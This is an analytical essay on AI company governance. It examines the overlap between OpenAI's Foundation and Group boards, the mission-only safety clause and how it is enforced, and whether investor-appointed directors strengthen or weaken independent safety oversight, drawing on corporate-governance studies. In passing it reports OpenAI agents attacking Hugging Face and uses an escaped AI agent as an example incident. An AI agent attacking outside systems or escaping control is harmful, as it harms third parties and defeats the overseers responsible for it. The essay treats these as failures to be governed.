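When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation held 26 percent of the stock and Microsoft held 27 percent. A dismissal that the Foundation opposed would have needed about 90 percent of the remaining votes, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacement. The dismissal vote gives investors little power, but it could give them more as new share sales reduce the Foundation's percentage.

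### Nine people on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. The overlap also gives the Foundation's directors inside knowledge of the business, while a completely separate board would depend more on what the company chose to tell it.

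The nine directors are dual fiduciaries, much like the two men in *Weinberger*. The mission-only clause removes much of the conflict in safety decisions because it makes their duty the same on both boards. In other matters, they must serve the mission as Foundation directors but weigh it against stockholders' financial interests as Group directors.

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee wants 50 of the company's engineers to work for it, at a cost of $50 million a year. The Foundation's directors should want good oversight, while the Group's directors might object to the cost. The Foundation would have the final decision in such a dispute, but one is unlikely to arise because the same nine people sit on both boards.

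Removing a Group director would be even more awkward. If all eleven Foundation directors voted and a simple majority was enough, the two who serve only the Foundation would need four of the other nine to join them. Those four would have to vote to dismiss a colleague, possibly for a decision they had supported.

The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties on each, "to ensure that their duties are to the mission". That description fits their role at the Foundation but is too simple for the Group, where the law requires them to consider stockholders in ordinary business decisions. The Group's chief compliance officer provides the training together with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps train the directors who oversee the company on whom they owe duties to. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the Foundation's board has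 its own lawyers.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

California and Delaware gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to find a second director who, like Zico Kolter, would serve on its board but not on OpenAI Group's. Paul Christiano was appointed on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The Foundation said he would attend the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

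Christiano clearly meets Delaware's condition, but California's wording is less clear. The memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and he was not a director when OpenAI signed it. OpenAI had also said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which sounds like taking an existing member off the Group's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, though critical, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. The difference in numbers is small, since moving an existing director would have left eight of the Foundation's ten directors on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now.

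Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. He has promised to stay out of the center's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. This is essentially the complete abstention that *Weinberger* recommends. The nine directors on both boards could not all do the same, because only two people would be left to run the Foundation.

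### What "only the mission" allows

The memorandum applies the mission-only clause to "safety and security issues", a term whose limits are as unclear as the limits of the Safety and Security Committee's approval right. The clause does cover all of the committee's decisions, and the Group's decisions on the same matters. On that wording, the committee could bring a disputed release under the clause by formally reviewing it. The committee probably could not do the same for a lobbying campaign, because its work concerns how OpenAI develops and deploys models.

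The mission is also broader than safety. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation says its purpose is to ensure "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and finally removed every reference to safety. This probably matters less than it seems, because the memorandum relies on the certificate rather than the tax forms. Delaware's attorney general also described the mission as including safe development. Still, a director could reasonably argue that humanity benefits from getting a useful model sooner.

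Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that will help doctors but will also make some cyberattacks easier. Two more months of work would prevent most of those attacks but cost $3 billion in sales. If the directors treated the release as an ordinary business matter, they could weigh the $3 billion against the harm to the victims. Under the mission-only clause, they cannot count the $3 billion as a loss to stockholders, though they can consider the patients who would have to wait two months.

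A director could still raise the money as part of an argument about the mission, saying that OpenAI needs the $3 billion to pay for safety research, or that customers would turn to a less careful competitor. The director could also cite the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, which includes technical leadership among its aims. These arguments may be sincere and even correct. One test of the research argument is whether OpenAI could pay for the research without the sales. If it could, losing the $3 billion would mainly hurt the stockholders, and the clause requires directors to ignore that harm.

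Managers could also divide the decision by asking the safety committee to judge the safeguards while the Group's board sets the launch date, price and first customers as commercial matters. The committee could still refuse, but only after salespeople had promised the model to customers. It would be safer to treat the whole release as a safety matter until the committee has approved it, and only then discuss the price.

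The clause could also face a legal challenge. It relies on a part of Delaware law that lets a charter change how a board manages a company. But the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests, including those of stockholders, and provides that the PBC rules prevail where they differ from general corporate law. A large investor who objected to a long pause could argue that a charter cannot require directors to ignore one of those interests.

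The investor would probably find it hard to win. Two attorneys general insisted on the clause, and investors who bought shares afterward knew about it or could have. A judge might also decide that directors can balance the interests across the whole business even if they give stockholders no weight in a few dangerous decisions. No court appears to have settled the question.

### Who could enforce the clause

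The people whom the clause is meant to protect cannot sue OpenAI Group's directors for ignoring it. Investors have more access to the courts, but they have little reason to enforce a rule that bars directors from considering investors' profits. They might sue after a disaster that made their shares collapse, but that would be too late to prevent it.

The Foundation has the power and the duty to act. It can remove directors, and if the Group ignored the safety committee's approval right, the Foundation could presumably sue for breach of contract. But a majority of the Foundation's board would have to support the suit, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the Group.

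That leaves the attorneys general. California's agreement is with the nonprofit, and disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain argues that the states could also intervene if the Foundation failed to remove directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. The state would then have to prove both that the Group's directors had considered profit and that the Foundation's directors had breached their own duties by tolerating it.

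Proof would be difficult because careless directors and greedy ones can make the same decision. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed. But the clause governs what directors consider, and nobody has shown publicly that a director took part in the decision to resume the hacking tests, or that money influenced it.

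Written reasons would make such a case easier to judge. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the safety committee to record why it approves each important release, at the time of approval. The record would also help a director who had honestly considered only the mission, especially if the model later caused harm. Without it, a judge might have to reconstruct the decision years later from the memories of people with a strong interest in defending it.

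## Do investor-appointed directors make independent oversight more or less likely?

Outside investors cannot appoint a director at either OpenAI or Anthropic, although they elected one of Anthropic's before its stock offering.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, most start-ups give investors seats on their boards. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced the boards of 7,780 companies with venture capital from 2002 to 2017. The average board had 4.5 members: about two venture capitalists, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors. Founders and executives usually had the most seats at first, but by the fourth round of financing venture capitalists controlled 62 percent of boards. Other AI start-ups will probably follow this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic may have protected their independence by keeping investors off their boards, or they may have lost some useful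 critics.

### The case against investors' directors

The argument that investor-appointed directors make independent oversight less likely has three premises. An investor's director depends on the investor for pay and a career. Safety decisions sometimes cost the investor money. Courts rarely punish a director who favors the investor, as long as the decision looks like ordinary business judgment. If all three are true, a board with such directors will tend to favor the investor when it makes decisions about safety.

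The first premise is true of directors who work for the investor. Suppose a venture fund owns 5 percent of an AI company worth $100 billion, and one of the fund's partners sits on the board. Venture firms commonly keep about 20 percent of their funds' profits, and this partner gets a tenth of the firm's share. If a delay lowers the company's value by 3 percent, the fund loses $150 million and the partner loses about $3 million. A retired engineer nominated by the same fund and paid a flat fee loses nothing.

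Coffee, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Activist Directors and Agency Costs*, found signs that this difference affects behavior. They studied 475 agreements, made between 2000 and 2015, in which listed companies gave board seats to the nominees of activist funds, which buy a company's stock and press it to change. They measured leakage, the share of the stock's reaction to important news that came before the company published the news. After an activist's nominee joined the board, leakage rose by 25 to 27 percentage points compared with similar companies. The increase came from boards that included a hedge fund employee. Outside experts the funds nominated did not seem to cause it.

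Coffee and colleagues could not tell who was trading on the information or whether the trades were illegal. But a fund that hears early about a merger could also hear early that directors are considering delaying a model's release, and could object before they decide. Funds included one of their own employees in about 70 percent of the groups of directors they nominated, so the retired engineer is the exception.

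The second premise is only partly true, because investors also lose money from accidents. Suppose six more months of testing would cost an AI company 2 percent of its value but prevent an accident that would destroy half of it. An investor who plans to hold the stock for decades should want the delay if the chance of the accident is above 4 percent. If only a quarter of such accidents would become public by next year, an investor who plans to sell then should want the delay only if the chance is above 16 percent, unless buyers would notice the danger and pay less for the stock.

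If the chance of an accident were 10 percent, the two investors would disagree about releasing the model, and a director who represented the long-term holder would help a safety committee. But at 3 percent, both would want to release it, even if the accident would kill thousands of people who owned no stock.

Nobody knows how much an AI accident would hurt a company's share price. Less than four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI sold stock at a lower valuation than it had hoped for. The attack may have contributed to the lower valuation, but plenty of investors still wanted to buy.

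Large index investors may have the strongest financial reasons to worry about AI accidents. They own part of nearly every big company, so they would lose money if an accident damaged banks or power grids, not only if it hurt the AI company itself. Coffee and colleagues report that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard together held 18.4 percent of the stock of the S&P 500 companies. But these investors rarely put anyone on a board. In 2016 activist funds won a record 131 board seats, 95 percent of them through private agreements without a vote by other shareholders. The big index investors complained that these agreements left them out.

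Venture funds tend to be less patient. Corporate Board Member's *VC Funds Face Risk Appointing Representatives To Board* describes investors who want a tenfold return in five years and would rather sell a slow-growing company than wait. It adds that a fund and the other stockholders seldom disagree when a company is wildly successful. That may be true of the leading AI companies, but agreement among stockholders does not protect people outside the company, since the stockholders may all agree to release a model too soon.

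The closest evidence about harm to outsiders comes from a study by Brian Connelly and three colleagues. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Activist Board Members Can Be a Boon for Shareholders*, activist investors' directors often benefit shareholders but also tend to make managers more short-sighted, and reports of harm to other people the company affects increase. This supports the case against investors' directors, but with reservations, because activists choose companies already in difficulty, and a public fight over a company may lead journalists to report harm they would otherwise have missed.

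The third premise, about the law, is weaker for company sales than for safety decisions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2016) warned that conflicts of interest and hurried procedures make venture investors' directors more vulnerable to lawsuits, and the Trados directors spent years in court. But stockholders who profit from a hasty release have nothing to sue about, and the people it endangers cannot sue the directors.

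The three premises together are most convincing when the director is a partner in a fund that expects to sell its stake soon. Even then, one director may not change what the board does.

### One seat out of seven

Suppose an investor appointed one of the seven directors on a board. The board is voting on whether to delay a model, and four votes win.

| The other six directors | If the investor's director votes to delay | If the investor's director votes to release |
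|---|---|---|
| 3 for delay, 3 for release | Delay, 4–3 | Release, 4–3 |
| 4 for delay, 2 for release | Delay, 5–2 | Delay, 4–3 |
| 2 for delay, 4 for release | Release, 4–3 | Release, 5–2 |

The investor's director decides the result only when the others split evenly. If each of the other six were equally likely to vote either way, regardless of what their colleagues did, this would happen about 31 percent of the time. If each had an 80 percent chance of voting for release, it would happen about 8 percent of the time.

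Directors often vote in groups, which can make the vote of an investor's director decisive or irrelevant. On a seven-member board with three founders who always want to release a model and three safety experts who always want to wait, the investor's director decides every dispute. If a trust chose four of the seven directors and those four always voted together, the investor's director would never change the outcome.

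When the other six are not evenly split, the investor's director can still change the outcome by bringing in information. Take the last row of the table, where four of the others want to release the model. Suppose the investor's analysts discover that the company ran its main safety test on an older version of the model. If the investor's director votes for delay, changing one colleague's mind is enough to delay the release. If the discovery has an independent 30 percent chance of persuading each of the four, the chance that it persuades at least one is 76 percent.

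An investor's director can also pass board information to the fund. If four of the other directors want a delay, the investor's director can tell the fund, which can warn the chief executive that it may not join the next financing. Once again, only one director has to change sides. A board observer, who has no vote, could do nearly as much. Coffee and colleagues found that information leakage began even when activists received only observer status.

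Boards often deal with a conflict by asking the affected director not to vote. On this board, that leaves six directors, who may split three to three. A tie delays a model's release if the company needs the board's approval, but the release goes ahead if managers can proceed unless the board stops them. A company that expects its investor-appointed directors to abstain should decide in advance which rule applies.

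### The case for investors' directors

If investors don't appoint a director, the seat may go to someone who owes it to the chief executive. An investor's director usually doesn't depend on the chief executive for the seat, so they can argue with management without risking it.

Directors appointed by activist investors seem willing to replace chief executives. Coffee and colleagues cite figures showing that since 2013 about 23 percent of chief executives at companies targeted by activists left each year, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. Over two years, those rates would mean departures of about 41 percent and 23 percent. A consulting firm separately found that 55 percent left within two years when activists won at least one seat. Many of these companies were doing badly, so their chief executives might have left anyway, but the boards still did not seem afraid to challenge them.

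But founders have some say in who invests. Ewens and Malenko found that, after the second financing, venture capitalists controlled about 60 percent of boards at start-ups that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25 percent at those that first raised money in 2013. Venture capital had become more plentiful, which strengthened founders' bargaining position. Venture capitalists also became less likely to control boards in industries where cloud computing had reduced how much money a new company needed. A founder with several offers can choose the investor who promises to interfere least, and the director that investor appoints may scrutinize the founder no more than a friend would.

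Investors may not want to restrain a founder who is making them rich. In November 2023, an investor-appointed director on OpenAI's board might have insisted on a better investigation and a clearer explanation, but would probably have voted to keep Sam Altman. Investors are most useful against a founder who is wasting their money or secretly enriching himself. For example, an investor-appointed director would have good reason to ask whether OpenAI was overpaying companies in which Altman owned shares.

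A known conflict is also easier to manage than a hidden one. The other directors know that a fund's partner works for the fund and can ask the partner to leave during a sensitive discussion, but they may not know that a professor on the board hopes for a donation from the chief executive.

Coffee and colleagues' results suggest that simple precautions work, since the leaks were concentrated at companies whose agreements had no confidentiality terms. When an agreement restricted what the new directors could share, the company's stock gained about 2 percent, adjusted for the market, over the five days around the announcement, compared with 0.4 percent when it didn't. Most of the agreements contained no such terms, even though the companies knew about the conflict.

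### A tie-breaker whom both sides choose

Start-up boards often include an independent director who can break ties between the founders and the investors. In Ewens and Malenko's sample, the median board after the second financing had two executives, two venture capitalists and one independent director.

Broughman's *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance* explains why both sides might want this. It compares the arrangement to final-offer arbitration, in which each side makes one proposal and the arbitrator must pick one. Suppose a cautious founder wants eight months of safety tests, the investors want none, and the independent director thinks three months is about right. If each side proposes what it wants most, the investors win, because zero is closer to three than eight is. The founder would do better to propose five months. The investors would then have to propose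 more than one month to win, and the two sides would keep moving toward three.

The independent director can therefore make both sides more reasonable without casting many deciding votes. But the director has a narrower range of options if the founder also wants to hurry. If the founder proposes one month and the investors propose none, a director who believes the model needs six months can get only one. On a real board, the director could propose six months but would need votes from one of the two sides to pass the proposal.

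Ewens and Malenko's evidence fits the idea that independent directors settle disputes between founders and investors. A start-up was 19 percent more likely to have an independent director with a tie-breaking vote when its first investors included a firm with a record of replacing chief executives. It was less likely to have one when the investors had backed the same founder before, presumably because the two sides already trusted each other. But founders and investors who trust each other can still underestimate the danger of their product, so outsiders might most need a tie-breaking director at companies where the two sides seem unlikely to disagree.

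This balance often does not last. When it ended, control of the board went to the venture capitalists 85 percent of the time. Later independent directors tended to be experienced executives who joined as the company prepared to go public, and their main job seems to have been giving advice. An AI start-up could therefore lose its tie-breaking director as its models became more powerful.

Anthropic fills its seventh seat in a similar way, but the two sides are the trust and a committee that the founders are expected to control. Investors have no part in the choice.

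### Board 3.0

The law professors Gilson and Gordon (2020) argue in *Board 3.0* that listed companies should copy some of the boards that professional investors run. They say ordinary independent directors have too little knowledge of the company, too few staff and too little reason to work hard. Their example is the bank JPMorgan, whose workforce grew from 9,662 in 1976 to 256,981 in 2019, while its board shrank from 24 directors in 1975 to 11 or 12 by 2002. In 2012 the bank lost about $6.2 billion on trades that it had at first described as a way to reduce risk.

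Private equity firms, which buy whole companies to improve and resell them, supervise more closely. The boards of these companies rarely have more than six members, and some meet every week. The directors from the firm are usually in mid-career, have a lot of money at stake and can call on the firm's analysts. The firm may spend thousands of hours a year on one company.

Gilson and Gordon propose that a listed company could choose to add a few directors of this kind, who would sit on a strategy review committee with its own office of analysts. The company would pay them mainly in stock that they had to hold for a long time, and would limit their terms, partly to reduce the risk of capture. The ordinary directors would continue to run the committees that check whether the company obeys the law.

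The analysts would be just as useful for safety. In the earlier example, a part-time director with 200 hours a year could look into only four difficult questions about an AI model. Ten analysts working 1,800 hours each could look into 360. They could also find out things that managers had not thought to mention, such as a warning that a team leader never passed on.

Paying in stock is harder to justify. Gilson and Gordon point out that ordinary directors are cautious because they gain little from a bold strategy and could lose their reputations in a scandal. They think this caution makes directors worse at judging strategy, but accept that it may help them oversee compliance. That is a good reason to leave compliance to the ordinary directors. An AI company that put its new, highly motivated directors in charge of safety would be giving the job to people it had rewarded for growth.

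Investors could also judge the new directors' work on strategy by watching the company's results for a few years, but safety results arrive too rarely to judge their work on safety that way. If a careless board runs a 2 percent risk of a disaster each year, it still has an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and it would look competent until one happened. Outsiders would need other evidence, such as whether the analysts' findings held up when someone else repeated the tests.

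A safety version of Board 3.0 should therefore keep the analysts, frequent meetings and term limits, but pay fixed fees. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups, and the analysts would fit naturally there.

Gilson and Gordon also suggest letting a private equity firm buy a large stake and receive special stock that elects directors for a set period. Anthropic's trust already holds stock that elects directors, but its trustees work part-time and lack an investment firm's large staff of analysts. Giving the trust a research staff would make it more like a good private equity owner, without selling the company.

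### What happens when workers get seats

In many European countries, the law gives workers seats on company boards, and researchers have measured the effects of those seats better than the effects of investor-appointed directors.

German stock corporations once had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. A reform ended this requirement for companies incorporated after August 10, 1994, but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies incorporated just before that date with those incorporated just after it. It also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules did not change.

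The worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 4 percent. If anything, companies with worker directors had slightly more capital. Some economists had predicted that these companies would invest less, for fear that workers would use their seats to demand the profits.

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), a later summary, gives several likely reasons. Shareholders' directors can outvote workers' directors who hold only a third of the seats, the supervisory board does not set wages directly, and many European companies already listen to their workers in other ways. Even in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers have half the seats, shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote.

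The result suggests that adding one or two safety experts to an AI company's board may not make the company safer. On a board of seven, the other five directors could ignore two experts. Investors' directors may be just as easy to outvote, which is mildly reassuring. But an investor can threaten to withhold money, which worker directors usually cannot do, so one investor's seat might have more influence than two or three workers' seats.

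Finland had more encouraging results. From 1991, companies with at least 150 employees had to let workers take part in governance, in a form the two sides negotiated. They often agreed to share information rather than give workers much formal power. Jäger and Schoefer report small wage gains and larger gains in productivity. A seat with little power can apparently still help if people use it to share information. Safety researchers at an AI company could similarly elect a colleague to attend board meetings and report incidents, such as an escaped AI agent, directly to the directors.

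### How far a foundation should stand from its company

A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, and Danish companies have used a similar arrangement for generations. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The foundations' directors usually choose their own successors and earn no bonus when the company does well.

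In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied 110 foundation-owned companies over five years, mostly 2003 to 2008, to see whether the foundation's separation from its company mattered. They scored this separation on six features, such as whether the foundation had its own office, whether outside investors held some of the company's stock, and whether the two boards had different members. Companies with higher scores were more profitable.

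Companies earned 6.4 percent a year on their assets when no more than two people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's, compared with 3.8 percent when three or more did. Profits were highest when some, but no more than a quarter, of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed without making its board judge its own work.

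At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors (82 percent) also sit on the company's board. To bring the overlap below a quarter, the Foundation would have to cut that number to two, perhaps over several years.

The Danish evidence gives only tentative support for such a change. Hansmann and Thomsen say that the differences in profit look too large to come from board structure alone. They think many foundations ended up with their structures more or less by accident, which would make the comparison fairer, but well-run companies may also choose better structures. And a foundation that is good at making its company profitable might just be good at demanding profit, while OpenAI's Foundation needs distance for a different purpose.

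Denmark's foundation-owned banks are a closer parallel, because the concern there was excessive risk. The law required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on its bank's board. Several of these banks failed after the 2008 financial crisis because they had taken too much risk, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision. Denmark removed the requirement in 2011. The overlap between the boards did not prevent the failures, but it cannot fully explain them, because many banks without foundations also failed in that crisis.

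IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of companies in 28 countries, in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 percentage points higher than others on environmental, social and governance measures. Such scores often depend on good policies and thorough reports, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop a dangerous product. Thomsen also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less and survive longer, but replace their managers less often. A foundation may be patient enough to wait for safety tests but slow to dismiss a chief executive who skips them.

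### Where each answer holds

An investor's director makes independent oversight more likely if the seat would otherwise go to a friend of the chief executive, especially if the founder is careless and an accident would hurt the company. The investor should expect to hold the stock for many years, and the director should ideally be an outside expert who is paid a flat fee and has a duty to keep the board's discussions secret. Even a partner at a short-term fund may provide good oversight of matters such as fraud or a chief executive's private business deals, because the fund would lose money too.

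A director appointed by an investor makes independent oversight less likely if the seat would otherwise go to someone chosen by a trust or foundation for a safety mission. The damage is greatest when the other directors are evenly divided, the investor wants to sell soon, and most of the harm from an accident would fall on people who own no stock. The effect also depends on the founder, because investors can restrain one who is less cautious than they are but will tend to hurry one who is more cautious.

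Anthropic's founders say they belong in the cautious group. If they do, investor-appointed directors would probably push for earlier releases. If the founders become less cautious, perhaps because so much of their wealth is in Anthropic stock, an investor-appointed director could be a useful witness, but the founders now control the votes that would elect that director.

OpenAI could try having an investor-appointed director at less risk than Anthropic could. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the Foundation could appoint an investor's nominee to the company's board without giving that person a vote on the committee. The nominee could examine contracts and question managers, but would still have to leave the room when the company's board discussed a delay. At Anthropic, the safety and risk committee belongs to the same board that runs the business, so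 an investor's director would be harder to keep out of the committee's decisions.
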